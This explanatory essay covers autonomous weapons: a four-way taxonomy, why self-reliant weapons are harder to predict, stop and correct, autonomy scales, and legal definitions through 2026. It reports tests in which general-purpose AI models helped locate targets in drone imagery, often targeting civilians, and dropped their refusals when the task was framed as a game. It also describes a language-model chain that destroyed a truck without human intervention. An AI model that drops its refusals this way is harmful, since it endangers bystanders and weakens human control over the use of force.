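# Automatic, automated, autonomous and intelligent weapons, and why more self-reliant systems are harder to correct

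## Weapons that act on their own and what it takes to correct them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. A landmine fits this definition because it explodes when anyone or anything presses on it. So does a drone that searches an area with a camera and dives on whatever its software classes as a target. Writers on the subject sort such machines into four categories. An automatic system gives a fixed response to a simple trigger. An automated one follows many rules that programmers wrote in advance, an autonomous one works out its own steps towards a set goal, and an intelligent one also keeps a model of its situation, plans, and may learn as it goes. "Autonomous" can therefore mean either the third of these categories or, more broadly, any weapon that selects its own targets, including mines.

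Correcting any of these weapons when it goes wrong means stopping, redirecting or repairing it to bring it back to what its operators intend. A common worry is that correction gets harder as weapons become more self-reliant, meaning that they do more, for longer and over a wider area, without human input. This worry is hard to state precisely because a weapon can be self-reliant in one respect and closely controlled in another.

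### From activation to impact

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) uses "weapon system" to mean a munition together with its launcher, its sensors, the targeting process and any radio links the attack needs.

Between activation and impact, a person or a machine has to search for, identify, select and engage a target. Searching means sweeping an area with sensors for heat, noise, radar signals or shapes in a camera image. Identifying means working out what a signal comes from, usually by comparing it with a stored description. Selecting means choosing one target. Engaging means carrying out the attack, which includes aiming, timing the shot, guiding the munition to the target and setting off the charge. An engagement is one attack by a weapon on one target.

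Weapons differ in how many of these jobs they leave to people. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, an early guided munition, took over only the last stretch of the attack. A submarine crew found a ship, decided to sink it and fired in its direction. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of the propeller. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, does far more. This single-use weapon circles an area searching for a target, then dives on it. The crew sends it to a region where they believe there are enemy radars. People have written the criteria for a valid target, but the crew does not know which radar the Harpy will hit.

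Scharre points out in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* that the Harpy's seeker may work much like the one in an ordinary anti-radar missile, which a pilot fires at a radar the pilot has chosen. The Harpy stays in the air longer and probably scans a wider field. The only other difference is what the person launching it intends, so inspecting the hardware alone may not show whether a weapon is autonomous.

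### Three meanings of autonomy

Much of the confusion in this field comes from using "autonomy" to mean three different things. Scharre and Horowitz separate the task people hand over, the role people still play while the machine performs it, and the machine's complexity.

The task matters because it determines how much harm a machine can do. A mine and a toaster both run on a simple switch, and nobody supervises either one once it is on, but only the mine kills people. A machine can also be autonomous for one task and not another, so calling it autonomous means little without naming the task. A self-driving car, for example, may steer itself while a passenger chooses the destination. People may also still control machines described as "unmanned". The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* describes an assault without infantry, but adds that people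 steered the ground robots by remote control in a comparable operation in December 2024.

Three standard terms describe the human's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon waits for a person to approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve its engagements or halt it. Being on the loop gives operators less control than the term suggests. Scharre notes that they may not know a system is malfunctioning until it has already attacked the wrong target, and by then they can only prevent further mistakes.

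These labels apply to individual tasks rather than whole weapons. For example, a fighter pilot may fire at an aircraft too far away to see. A computer finds and identifies the aircraft from radar data, and the pilot has no picture of it but decides whether to shoot. After launch, the pilot may be unable to recall the missile. A human is therefore in the loop for target selection but not for the missile's flight.

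Complexity is also a separate matter. A landmine is about as simple as a weapon can be, yet it is wholly unsupervised. Scharre thinks people are right to leave mines out of most debates on autonomous weapons, since a simple device is predictable and whoever laid it knows where they put it. That argument is weaker for mines with a longer reach. An encapsulated torpedo mine sits in the sea until a ship passes, then opens and releases a torpedo that tracks a nearby vessel. It has no more supervision than a landmine but much more freedom of action. The fighter pilot, by contrast, has sophisticated radar and software but still makes the choice.

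### What armed forces field in 2026

Supervised weapons that choose their own targets have been in service for decades, mostly to stop missiles and rockets that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had such defences or were developing them, among them the American Aegis and Patriot missile systems and the Dutch Goalkeeper gun. In Ukraine, drones are becoming more self-reliant because jamming cuts the radio link between drone and pilot. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, describes drones that pilots fly by hand until neural networks, software whose behaviour comes from training on data, recognise the target and steer the last stretch. Ukrainian forces also use small swarms in which, according to The Decoder, a person marks the area to attack and the drones coordinate which one strikes and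 when. The United States plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be its twelfth combatant command, as Peniston (2026) reported in September in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives 1 October 2027 as the target date for initial operations and says that the command needs authorisation from Congress. The officials in charge define its mission in terms of "unmanned" systems, so "autonomous" in its name probably covers many machines that people pilot remotely.

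Scharre wrote in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist"; the Harpy was one of a few exceptions at the time. The remark is now out of date. Kryzhanivska writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026) records Ukrainian trials of drones that detect and strike moving ground targets by themselves. Systems from six of the seven companies passed, and the testers recommended them for purchase.

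The best-documented attack took place on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts examined the wreckage of that drone and others like it and found that they had cameras but no antennas, and that each carried a cheap Nvidia minicomputer. The experts said the code showed which kinds of target the software had learned to recognise. They believe that an operator sets the course, for instance to a petrol station, and that the drone picks its final aim point on arrival, perhaps a propane tank.

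This evidence comes from one side in the war, though reporters did see the computers inside two other wrecks. It also doesn't show what the software did in the final seconds. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), the drone was trying to reach a petrol station when it hit a wall, and its debris killed the three. The case is therefore decent evidence that Russia is using weapons of this kind, but poor evidence that a machine chose those people as its target. The evidence for an earlier Ukrainian case is weaker. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that ten drones cut their own link in a 2024 test and killed Russian soldiers, but the account depends on one drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

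### What correction involves

Operators cannot call back a drone that has no antenna, so any control they have comes before launch, from knowing what it will do. This is one of two parts of what Scharre means by effective control. The first is that operators can predict how a system will behave in a given environment, including where it will fail, and so use it only where it will behave well. The second is that they can correct it when it misbehaves anyway.

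Correcting a fault takes a series of steps, and the fault remains if any one of them fails. First, someone has to notice that something is wrong. Scharre gives the example of a thermostat in an empty house, where the owner learns of a fault only on coming home. If the thermostat is connected to the internet, the owner can supervise it remotely, but only while watching it and able to change the setting.

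Then someone has to understand the fault well enough to choose a remedy. This is difficult even afterwards if the weapon flies without a data link, because it may leave no operator logs or video, according to Small Wars Journal. Next, someone has to stop the weapon. The time this takes largely determines its damage potential, the harm it can do before someone corrects it. Finally, the military has to repair the flaw. A software flaw in one weapon is likely to be in every identical weapon, so after dealing with the one that failed, the military still has to find and fix the rest.

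How hard a weapon is to correct depends on the kind of failure. Scharre considers a system to have failed when it no longer does what its operators intend, which can happen even when every component works perfectly. There are at least three kinds of failure to distinguish.

A broken part, such as a sensor that freezes or a fin that jams, is the easiest kind of fault to correct, because a technician can replace it and the same part in other weapons may be sound.

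The software may contain an error. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest rate would mean some 2,000 errors, though many may be harmless. Every aircraft with the same software has the same errors, but one good fix will also work for all of them.

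A system may also work exactly as designed, but in a situation its designers didn't foresee. For example, an enemy may capture a radar of a friendly type, or allied troops may set up a radar of the enemy's type. Even with a flawless seeker, a loitering munition will spare the captured radar and attack the allied one. A self-test would find no fault, and there is no part to replace, so the operators have to change the targeting criteria or the places where they use the weapon. An enemy can also create such situations on purpose, by sending false signals or by exploiting behavior it has learned to expect from the system.

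In practice the last two kinds overlap. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Scharre, who takes the story from a retired general's remarks on television, classifies it as an unforeseen interaction with the environment. It could just as easily be called a bug, since the designers knew the date line existed but missed its effect on their code.

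The thesis that more self-reliant weapons are harder to correct means that their failures are harder to predict, notice and understand, and that the weapon is harder to stop and to repair along with all its copies. The thesis leaves open how often failures occur, since a weapon could fail very rarely and still be nearly impossible to correct when it did. Scharre separates the probability of a failure from its consequences. He accepts that autopilots have made flying safer and that an autonomous system capable of its task may well outperform people in normal conditions.

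Sophistication also has advantages. Simple systems are brittle, meaning that they fail outside the conditions their designers anticipated, and a more capable system copes with more conditions. But according to Scharre, even well-trained operators find it harder to identify the more capable system's limits.

The landmine only partly fits the thesis that more self-reliant weapons are harder to correct. Its behaviour is easy to predict because it does one thing in one place, but it may lie unwatched for years, and no signal will switch it off. An air defence system with an attentive crew is hard to predict in every detail but fairly easy to shut down. If self-reliant weapons do prove harder to correct, the cause could be that people have lost contact with the machine or that it has become too complex to follow. Better radio links would help only with lost contact.

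## Four kinds of system: how each one turns input into action

Every weapon that acts on its own turns sensor readings into an action. An automatic system does almost no processing between the two, while an intelligent agent may revise a plan many times before it fires. The more processing a weapon does, the more an operator has to know to predict what it will do.

The widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) starts with a very simple program, a table that lists the right action for every possible history of sensor readings. A table just for playing chess would need about 35^100 entries. Nobody could build it, so every practical design replaces it with something shorter, such as a few rules or a method for working out the right action.

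Suppose a small base has a radar, a camera and a gun to protect it from attack drones. A photographer loses the radio link to a hobby drone, and the wind carries the drone towards the base at 12 metres per second. The base's defence could be any of the four kinds of system, and what happens to the hobby drone depends on which kind it is.

### Automatic systems: a threshold and a reflex

An automatic system compares one or very few measurements with a threshold and gives a fixed response. A mechanical thermostat switches the heater on below a set temperature. According to Sagramsingh's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a mine explodes when it senses enough pressure, movement, sound, magnetism or vibration. Russell and Norvig call this design a simple reflex agent. It follows condition–action rules, such as "if the car in front is braking, brake", and keeps no memory of earlier readings.

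*What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) uses the term "abstraction gap" for the distance between what a user asks for and what the machine has to do. A thermostat has a narrow gap because a request to keep the room at 21 °C translates directly into switching the heater on or off.

The automatic version of the base's defence needs one line:

- If anything moves within 500 metres, fire.

The gun shoots at the hobby drone when it crosses the 500-metre line, and would do the same to a goose or a friendly helicopter. Operators can predict what the gun will shoot at if they know that one distance and what is likely to move nearby. The system fails whenever something other than the intended target crosses the line.

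In the winter of 1943–44, two German submarines sank when their own Wren homing torpedoes circled back towards the noise of their propellers, as Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018). To prevent this, Germany added a straight run at the start of the Wren's course, and crews dived and went silent after firing. The Allies then towed noisemakers behind their ships to draw the torpedoes away. Owners can easily predict and adjust a weapon this simple, but an enemy can also easily fool it.

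### Automated systems: many written rules

An automated system checks several measurements against rules that programmers wrote in advance. Air defence systems largely work this way. According to *Army of None*, people decide which threats the system should engage or ignore, and the rules may vary with a threat's direction, angle and speed. Some systems also have modes that put the crew either in the loop or on the loop.

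In the automated version of the base's defence, the software runs down a list and stops at the first line that fits:

1. If the crew has set the mode to "hold", do not fire.
2. If the object sends a friendly identification code, do not fire.
3. If it is inside the corridor reserved for civilian flights, do not fire.
4. If it is more than 1,500 metres away, keep tracking it.
5. If it is flying faster than 15 metres per second and heading within 20 degrees of the base, fire.
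6. If it is within 300 metres, fire.
7. Otherwise, alert the crew.

The hobby drone sends no code and is outside the corridor, but it is too slow for line 5, so the software alerts the crew when the drone is 1,500 metres away. The crew then has 100 seconds to look at it and set the mode to "hold" before it comes within 300 metres and the gun fires. A gust that pushed the drone to 16 metres per second would remove that delay. An attack drone flying at 14 metres per second would also trigger only an alert at first, and once it came within 300 metres the gun would have about 21 seconds to stop it.

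Operators can work this out on paper if they know the rules, their order and the current settings. The list distinguishes two modes, two answers about the code, two about the corridor, three distance bands, two speeds and two headings, which makes 96 combinations. An engineer could check them all by hand, but ten more yes-or-no conditions would raise the number to 98,304. Such systems fail when a combination arises that nobody thought through, or when the crew loses track of a setting.

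Line 5 needs some memory, because the software works out a heading by comparing successive radar readings. Russell and Norvig treat a reflex agent with this kind of memory, or internal state, as a separate type. Their example is a driver behind an older car whose brake lights and tail lights are hard to tell apart in a single image. The driver has to remember the previous image to tell whether the red lights have just come on.

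### Autonomous systems: a goal, a model and a planner

An autonomous system receives a goal and works out the steps itself. In Russell and Norvig's example, whether a taxi at a junction should turn left, turn right or go straight on depends on its destination, so the program needs more than a description of the junction. It also needs a model of how its surroundings change by themselves and how its own actions affect them. It uses the model to predict the result of each option and takes one that leads to the goal. A program that works this way is called a goal-based agent. A utility-based agent also gives each outcome a number, so that it can trade off conflicting goals, such as speed and safety.

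In the autonomous version of the defence, the goal is to protect the base without shooting down harmless aircraft:

1. Estimate from the camera image how likely each object is to be an attack drone. Call this probability p.
2. Predict where each object will be over the next 30 seconds.
3. Work out the expected cost of each possible response.
4. Carry out the response with the lowest expected cost, then look again and repeat.

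Suppose the designers assign a penalty of 100 to a hit on the base and 25 to shooting down a harmless drone. Assume for simplicity that an attack drone always hits the base unless the gun fires, and that the gun never misses. If p is the probability that the object is an attack drone, waiting has an expected penalty of 100p and firing has an expected penalty of 25(1 − p). Firing has the lower expected penalty whenever p is above 0.2, so the gun will fire at an object that the software rates as 75% likely to be harmless. This behavior follows from the two penalties, though nobody wrote it as a rule and the designers may not have noticed it.

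In good light, the software estimates a probability (p) of 0.1 that the hobby drone is a threat. The expected loss is 10 from waiting and 22.5 from firing, so the gun does not fire. At dusk, a camera hanging under the drone looks like a grenade, and p rises to 0.3. The expected loss is now 30 from waiting and 17.5 from firing, so the gun fires.

The value of p usually comes from a learned classifier, a neural network that sorts images into categories. During training, a program adjusts the network's numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels people gave to example images. Even the designers may be unable to tell from these numbers why the network classified an image as it did. Scharre describes an experiment in which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found images that look like static or wavy lines to people but that a network classified as animals or other objects with more than 99.6%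 confidence. Operators can't foresee such errors by imagining what might look to them like an attack drone.

To predict what this version will do, the crew would need to know the goal, the costs, the contents of the model and the kinds of image that confuse the classifier. In practice they will know at most the goal and the costs. *Army of None* describes users of autonomous systems as understanding the task but not necessarily how the system will perform it.

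A goal and a model can also make some corrections easier. Russell and Norvig point out that when it rains, a goal-based driver needs only new information about how well its brakes work to adjust all the relevant behaviour, whereas a reflex agent would need many of its rules rewritten. If the enemy starts using faster drones, engineers could likewise update only one speed in the base's model. But one wrong entry in the model also affects many decisions.

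### Intelligent agents: memory, tools and learning

Researchers have never agreed on what an agent is. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) gives a "weak" definition, under which an agent works without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds to changes around it and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. The stronger definition adds that engineers describe or build the system in terms of beliefs, intentions and similar notions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) still finds no standard definition. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use. A tool here is any function the program can call, such as a database search.

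*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) is an early design, drawn up for NATO, for a software agent that would run on the computers of a military vehicle or drone and fight malware there. No such agent existed at the time. The agent would first read the state of the computer and update a model of it, including the state's history and how it tends to change. It would then generate plans, select one, carry it out and monitor the effects. It would work with other agents when it could reach them, and learn from the results. Kott and colleagues wanted the agent to be this self-reliant because jamming would often cut the vehicle off from human experts. They accepted that it might disable useful software or delete important data.

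The agent version of the base's defence uses a language model and starts from a written order to protect the base from drones tonight and avoid harming civilians.

1. Take in the order, the radar map and the notes from earlier nights.
2. Draft a plan.
3. Use one tool, such as the camera, the register of civilian drones, the jammer or the gun.
4. Compare the result with the plan, revise the plan and return to step 3 until the sky is clear.
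5. Store notes on what happened.

On the first night the agent finds the hobby drone in the register and leaves it alone. A week later a slow quadcopter appears a few minutes before a real attack, and the agent stores a note about it. The next time a hobby drone appears, the agent may shoot it down, even though nobody has changed the order, the software or the gun. The crew could predict this only if they knew what the agent had stored since they last checked and how the language model would weigh it against the order.

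A system can change its behaviour in service by storing notes or by adjusting its model's parameters. Course slides from UMBC, a university in Maryland, list learning agents as a separate type, after utility-based agents. MIT's *6.034 Artificial Intelligence* (2004) divides a learning agent into four parts: one selects actions, a critic monitors the results, one makes improvements and one suggests experiments. The last part is awkward in a weapon because few commanders would want a gun that experiments. The critic is awkward too, because it needs information on whether each shot was right. If nobody identifies the wreckage of the hobby drone, the agent may wrongly record the shot as a success.

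Molina distinguishes off-line learning, in which the system has all its examples at the start, from on-line learning, in which examples arrive while it operates. A classifier that learned off-line stays the same until someone replaces it, so what operators find out about it remains true, but their knowledge of one that learns on-line goes out of date as it changes.

The base's four defences include a small classifier that takes in colour images of 640 by 480 pixels, and an agent whose language model is about as large as one that a company tested in 2026.

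| Version | Input to one decision | What people wrote | Learned parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 1 number | 1 rule with 1 threshold | None |
| Automated | 6 readings and settings | 7 rules with 4 thresholds, and a map of the corridor | None |
| Autonomous | 921,600 numbers per image, plus radar tracks | 1 goal, 2 costs and the planning program | About 5 million |
| Intelligent agent | An order, a radar map, stored notes and tool results | A short order and a set of tools | About 100 billion |

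The automated version has more drone-specific rules than the automatic one, but most of these rules disappear in the versions that follow. The crew can read a list of everything that determines how the automated system treats the hobby drone, whereas most of what determines the agent's response is in its learned parameters.

### Where the four-way distinction breaks down

Scharre's 2016 report describes how people use these terms and warns that there are no clear boundaries between them. "Automatic" covers toasters and mines, and "automated" covers programmable thermostats and many modern weapons. Some people reserve "autonomous" for systems that learn or adapt, while others also apply it to complex rule-based systems that pursue a goal. "Intelligent" covers machines, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and its quiz-show contestant Watson, that match people at a demanding mental task.

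This last category doesn't fit with the others because it depends on what a machine has achieved, not how it works. Deep Blue worked largely by searching through possible moves and scoring the resulting positions. Russell and Norvig use game-playing programs of this sort as examples of utility-based agents, so Deep Blue's mechanism places it with the autonomous systems. Molina notes that it could only play chess. To judge how hard a system is to correct, it is more useful to ask whether it has memory, tools and learning than whether it can beat a champion.

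Scharre moved self-driving cars from one category to another. The 2016 report lists them as automated. *Army of None* drops "intelligent" as a category and uses a self-driving car to explain "autonomous". The book also observes that people tend to call a machine autonomous while it is new and mysterious, then call it automated once they understand it, so the difference is "principally in the mind of the user".

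Wooldridge and Jennings make a similar point with an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch is described as a cooperative agent that transmits current when it believes someone wants it to. The description is consistent, but it adds nothing because everyone already understands how a switch works. Talk of beliefs and goals becomes useful when a mechanical explanation would be too long to be practical. On this view, calling a system "autonomous" partly reflects how little its operator understands it. That is a weakness in an engineering category, but the operator's lack of understanding matters a good deal to anyone who has to correct the machine.

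A system's category may also fail to explain why it surprised its user. Scharre owned a Nest, a thermostat that learns its owner's habits and that the 2016 report gives as an example of an autonomous system. When the family returned from holiday, the house was at 84 degrees Fahrenheit, although Scharre had set the thermostat online to 70 the night before. The hallway sensor had detected no movement, so a fixed rule, rather than anything the thermostat had learned, had returned it to its energy-saving setting.

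A weapon's category also doesn't show how closely people control it. The Harpy doesn't need sophisticated software, yet it can search unsupervised for two and a half hours, compared with about four and a half minutes for the HARM, an ordinary American anti-radar missile. The Aegis system has far more complex software and can carry out the whole sequence from tracking to firing, but Sagramsingh notes that crews usually run it in a mode that requires their input along the way.

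Many weapons combine several kinds of system. Lassiter and Bent describe hybrid designs that use quick reflexes for some tasks and planning for others. In Molina's traffic-light example, a simple controller switches the lights within set time limits, and a second program monitors the queues and adjusts the limits. The base's defence could put its classifier inside the written rules: if p is above 0.9, the object is within 1,500 metres and it is outside the civilian corridor, fire. The crew still couldn't predict the value of p for a given drone, but they could be sure that the gun would never fire into the corridor, as long as the position data were right. It therefore makes more sense to classify the parts of a weapon than the weapon as a whole.

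### Learned components and language models in current weapons

Automatic target recognition is older than modern machine learning. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, trace it to the 1970s and report that its performance fell quickly in cluttered surroundings or bad weather. In 2017 they called machine learning in weapons "still experimental" because it made the weapons' behaviour hard to predict.

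By 2026 learned components were in combat use, mainly for recognising targets and steering the last stretch of an attack. The Ukrainian drones that pilots fly by hand until a neural network takes over use them, and the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia probably did too, if the Ukrainian experts are right about the code they found. Both are mixtures in which a person picks the area or sets the course and the learned component responds to what the camera sees on arrival. Their behaviour on the way should be fairly easy to predict, and most of the uncertainty lies in the last few seconds.

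*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports on a Swedish drone that also selected its own target, but relied on a map that a person had drawn. The map serves the same purpose as the corridor in the base's rules. How well such a map protects civilians depends on whether the people who draw it know where the civilians are.

Some companies sell the software separately from the aircraft. Shield AI's Hivemind flies the company's own drone, and Fortune (2025) reports that the firm now has to convince established arms manufacturers that Hivemind can do more. If the firm succeeds, weapons that look quite different will share the same software.

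Companies have also tested language models in the planning role. TechSpot describes a test by the American company Scout AI in which someone typed a command into a system called Fury Orchestrator. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and assigned tasks to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and several drones. The smaller models sent commands to the software that drove the vehicle and flew the drones. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, and one of them blew up an unarmed truck, all without anyone intervening.

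Scout AI (2026) says in a February press release that a Fury demonstration in California used real vehicles and no scripted control. The demonstration is good evidence that a chain of language models can turn a one-sentence instruction into an explosion, but weaker evidence of how such a system behaves among civilians, because it was aimed at a truck put there as a target.

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) comes closer to that question. Vals AI asked general-purpose models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. The models usually complied and often targeted civilians, and those that refused went along once the researchers made the task look like a game. The tests involved no real weapon, and an arms manufacturer would presumably add its own training and rules. Still, designers who put a general-purpose model into a weapon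 should not rely on its refusals to protect bystanders.

GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* argues that the most capable models will probably need computing power outside the drone, and therefore a link that an enemy can jam. Smaller models can run on board but do less, so armed forces are likely to use both. The choice affects correction because the link to a distant model could also carry an order to stop, while a drone that runs its model on board can keep operating without a link.

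Software agents that attack computer networks may reach service sooner than language models that direct explosives. In *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) reports on documents that show the US Army trying to deploy autonomous AI agents to hack its adversaries. The NATO design confined destructive actions to the computer the agent was running on, so any damage would have stayed on a machine its owners could inspect. An agent that breaks into an enemy's network acts on other people's machines, where its owners may be unable to see what it has done.

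## Scales of autonomy and the dispute over definitions

Engineers have often tried to replace words such as "automated" and "autonomous" with a number. Lawyers and diplomats need a definition that settles whether a rule applies to a given weapon. Both the number and the definition are hard to set because a weapon can do one job entirely by itself and leave the next to its crew.

### Ten levels of automation

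The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), whose *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* dealt with underwater robots. In the shortened form that most writers now use, its ten levels are:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
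6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

Level 5 corresponds to a human in the loop and level 6 to a human on the loop. Level 7 is harder to place, because a crew that is told about each shot afterwards can still halt the next one. From level 7 upwards, the levels differ mainly in how much people are told, which affects whether they notice a fault. The scale leaves out how the machine works, so a landmine and a learning agent that never reports back are both at level 10, though the mine is far easier to predict.

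### Four grades instead of one

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, noted that the ten levels mostly describe who makes a decision. A system also has to acquire information, analyse it and carry out the decision, and designers can automate each of these functions to a different degree. Parasuraman and his colleagues therefore proposed grading all four functions separately. In air traffic control, for example, they would let a reliable computer do most of the gathering and analysis, but would let it only recommend an action when the risk was high.

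The American Patriot missile defence system can run in a mode where the crew approves each launch, or in one where it fires unless the crew stops it. A rough scoring of both modes on the ten levels looks like this:

| Function | What Patriot does | Approval mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The radar searches the sky and tracks objects | 7 | 7 |
| Analysing it | The computer classifies each object and ranks the threats | 7 | 7 |
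| Choosing an action | The computer picks what to fire at | 5 | 6 |
| Carrying it out | The missile launches and steers to the target | 7 | 7 |
| Average | | 6.5 | 6.75 |

If the crew does nothing, the missile launches in automatic mode but not in approval mode. Yet switching from approval to automatic mode raises the average by only a quarter of a point, the same amount it would rise if engineers changed the display to show the crew radar tracks only on request.

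In approval mode, the crew relies on an analysis at level 7 to make its decision, so describing the mode only as level 5 would also mislead. The crew sees a symbol that the computer has labelled as a missile, and if the label is wrong, they may approve a launch against a friendly aircraft.

People can still disagree about the four grades. Parasuraman and colleagues gave THAAD, another American missile defence system, a low grade for carrying out the action because a person gives the order to fire. But the interceptor then flies itself, so a high grade would be equally justified.

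### The case against fixed levels

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the department stop trying to define levels of autonomy. It thought the many Pentagon-funded studies of levels had not helped designers much because they concentrated on the computer and neglected how it works with its operator. A fixed level also suggests that a machine stays at it for a whole mission. In practice, a drone may take off by itself and then follow a route that a person has drawn while an operator controls its camera. The board wanted designers to work out, for each phase of a mission and each person involved, which decisions to hand to the machine and what they would give up by doing so.

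This advice is more useful to designers, who can go through a mission phase by phase, than to regulators, who have to decide at what point a rule starts to apply.

Numbered levels have since come back for AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses five, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only watch the agent's activity and switch it off in an emergency. Naming levels after the user partly answers the board's complaint. The paper also treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent could still stop for approval at every step. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) likewise grades autonomy separately from an agent's power to affect its surroundings, the complexity of its goals and the range of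 tasks it can do.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) measured how people used Anthropic's coding agent instead of assigning the agent a level of autonomy. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in more than 40%, which counts as giving up control on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but they also interrupted the agent more often.

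### Definitions based on the operator and on the machine

The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets" after activation without further input from its operator. This includes weapons that a crew supervises and can override. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the definition depends on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A landmine therefore fits the definition, but the directive's rules don't apply to it because a separate clause excludes mines and software for cyberspace operations. The cyberspace exclusion has become more important now that the US Army is trying to deploy agents that hack its adversaries.

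The text may soon change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about any revision that would compress testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

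The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a similar definition. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) focuses on autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. In 2021 the ICRC added that whoever launches the weapon does not choose the particular target, or know exactly when and where the strike will come, because a sensor triggers the strike when something matches a general description of a target.

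British doctrine from 2017 defined autonomy much more strictly. An autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", though its individual actions could be unpredictable even if its overall activity was not. The same document stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, a commitment that the strict definition made easy to keep. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cite it as a definition that seems to have served a political end. The Ministry of Defence adopted a less strict definition in 2022.

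Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, define an autonomous weapon partly by what happens inside the machine. It is an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to achieve a goal in changing surroundings, without another agent's direct intervention. It can identify, select or attack targets by itself, and people deploy it to exert physical force. It "may also" be able to change its transition rules, which determine how it moves from one state to the next. In the example of the base that defends itself against drones, the automated version changes an internal state whenever it stores a drone's latest position. It would change a transition rule if it replaced its threshold of 15 metres per second with one it set itself.

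### The wording that governments agreed in 2026

Governments have negotiated over autonomous weapons in Geneva since the 2010s, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In a 2024 submission, the United States said it had long considered a definition unnecessary because the law of war applies to every weapon. It had come to think one mattered after seeing that delegations disagreed about the outcome partly because they had different weapons in mind.

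The wording changed several times. In November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the group of experts had provisionally settled on systems that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. By December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) used "identify, select, and engage". The difference could affect whether the text covers mines, because a pressure mine selects its victim in a loose sense but can hardly be said to identify anyone.

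The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Lundgren and Wood quote the report as defining a lethal autonomous weapon as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by its operator, in a way that "results in loss of life". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that only capability counts under this definition, and that the group had rejected proposals based on a weapon's design purpose or primary function. On that reading, Patriot is an autonomous weapon even in approval mode, because the crew could switch it to automatic.

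The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", meaning a group that the people planning the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. The exception does not apply if they give the weapon only a category and leave it to select the objects to attack. The Harpy, which gets a description of enemy radars and a region to search, would therefore count as autonomous. A munition fired at a convoy that people have already found probably would not, even if it selected which truck to hit. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia is harder to classify. If the Ukrainian experts are right, an operator chose the petrol station and the software was to choose only the point of impact. Russia could therefore argue that a human chose the target.

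Lundgren and Wood think the agreed wording is too broad, because even a system that attacks only equipment can kill people when debris falls on an inhabited area. But a narrower text covering only weapons designed to kill would let a government exempt a weapon by describing its purpose differently.

### Lundgren and Wood's objection

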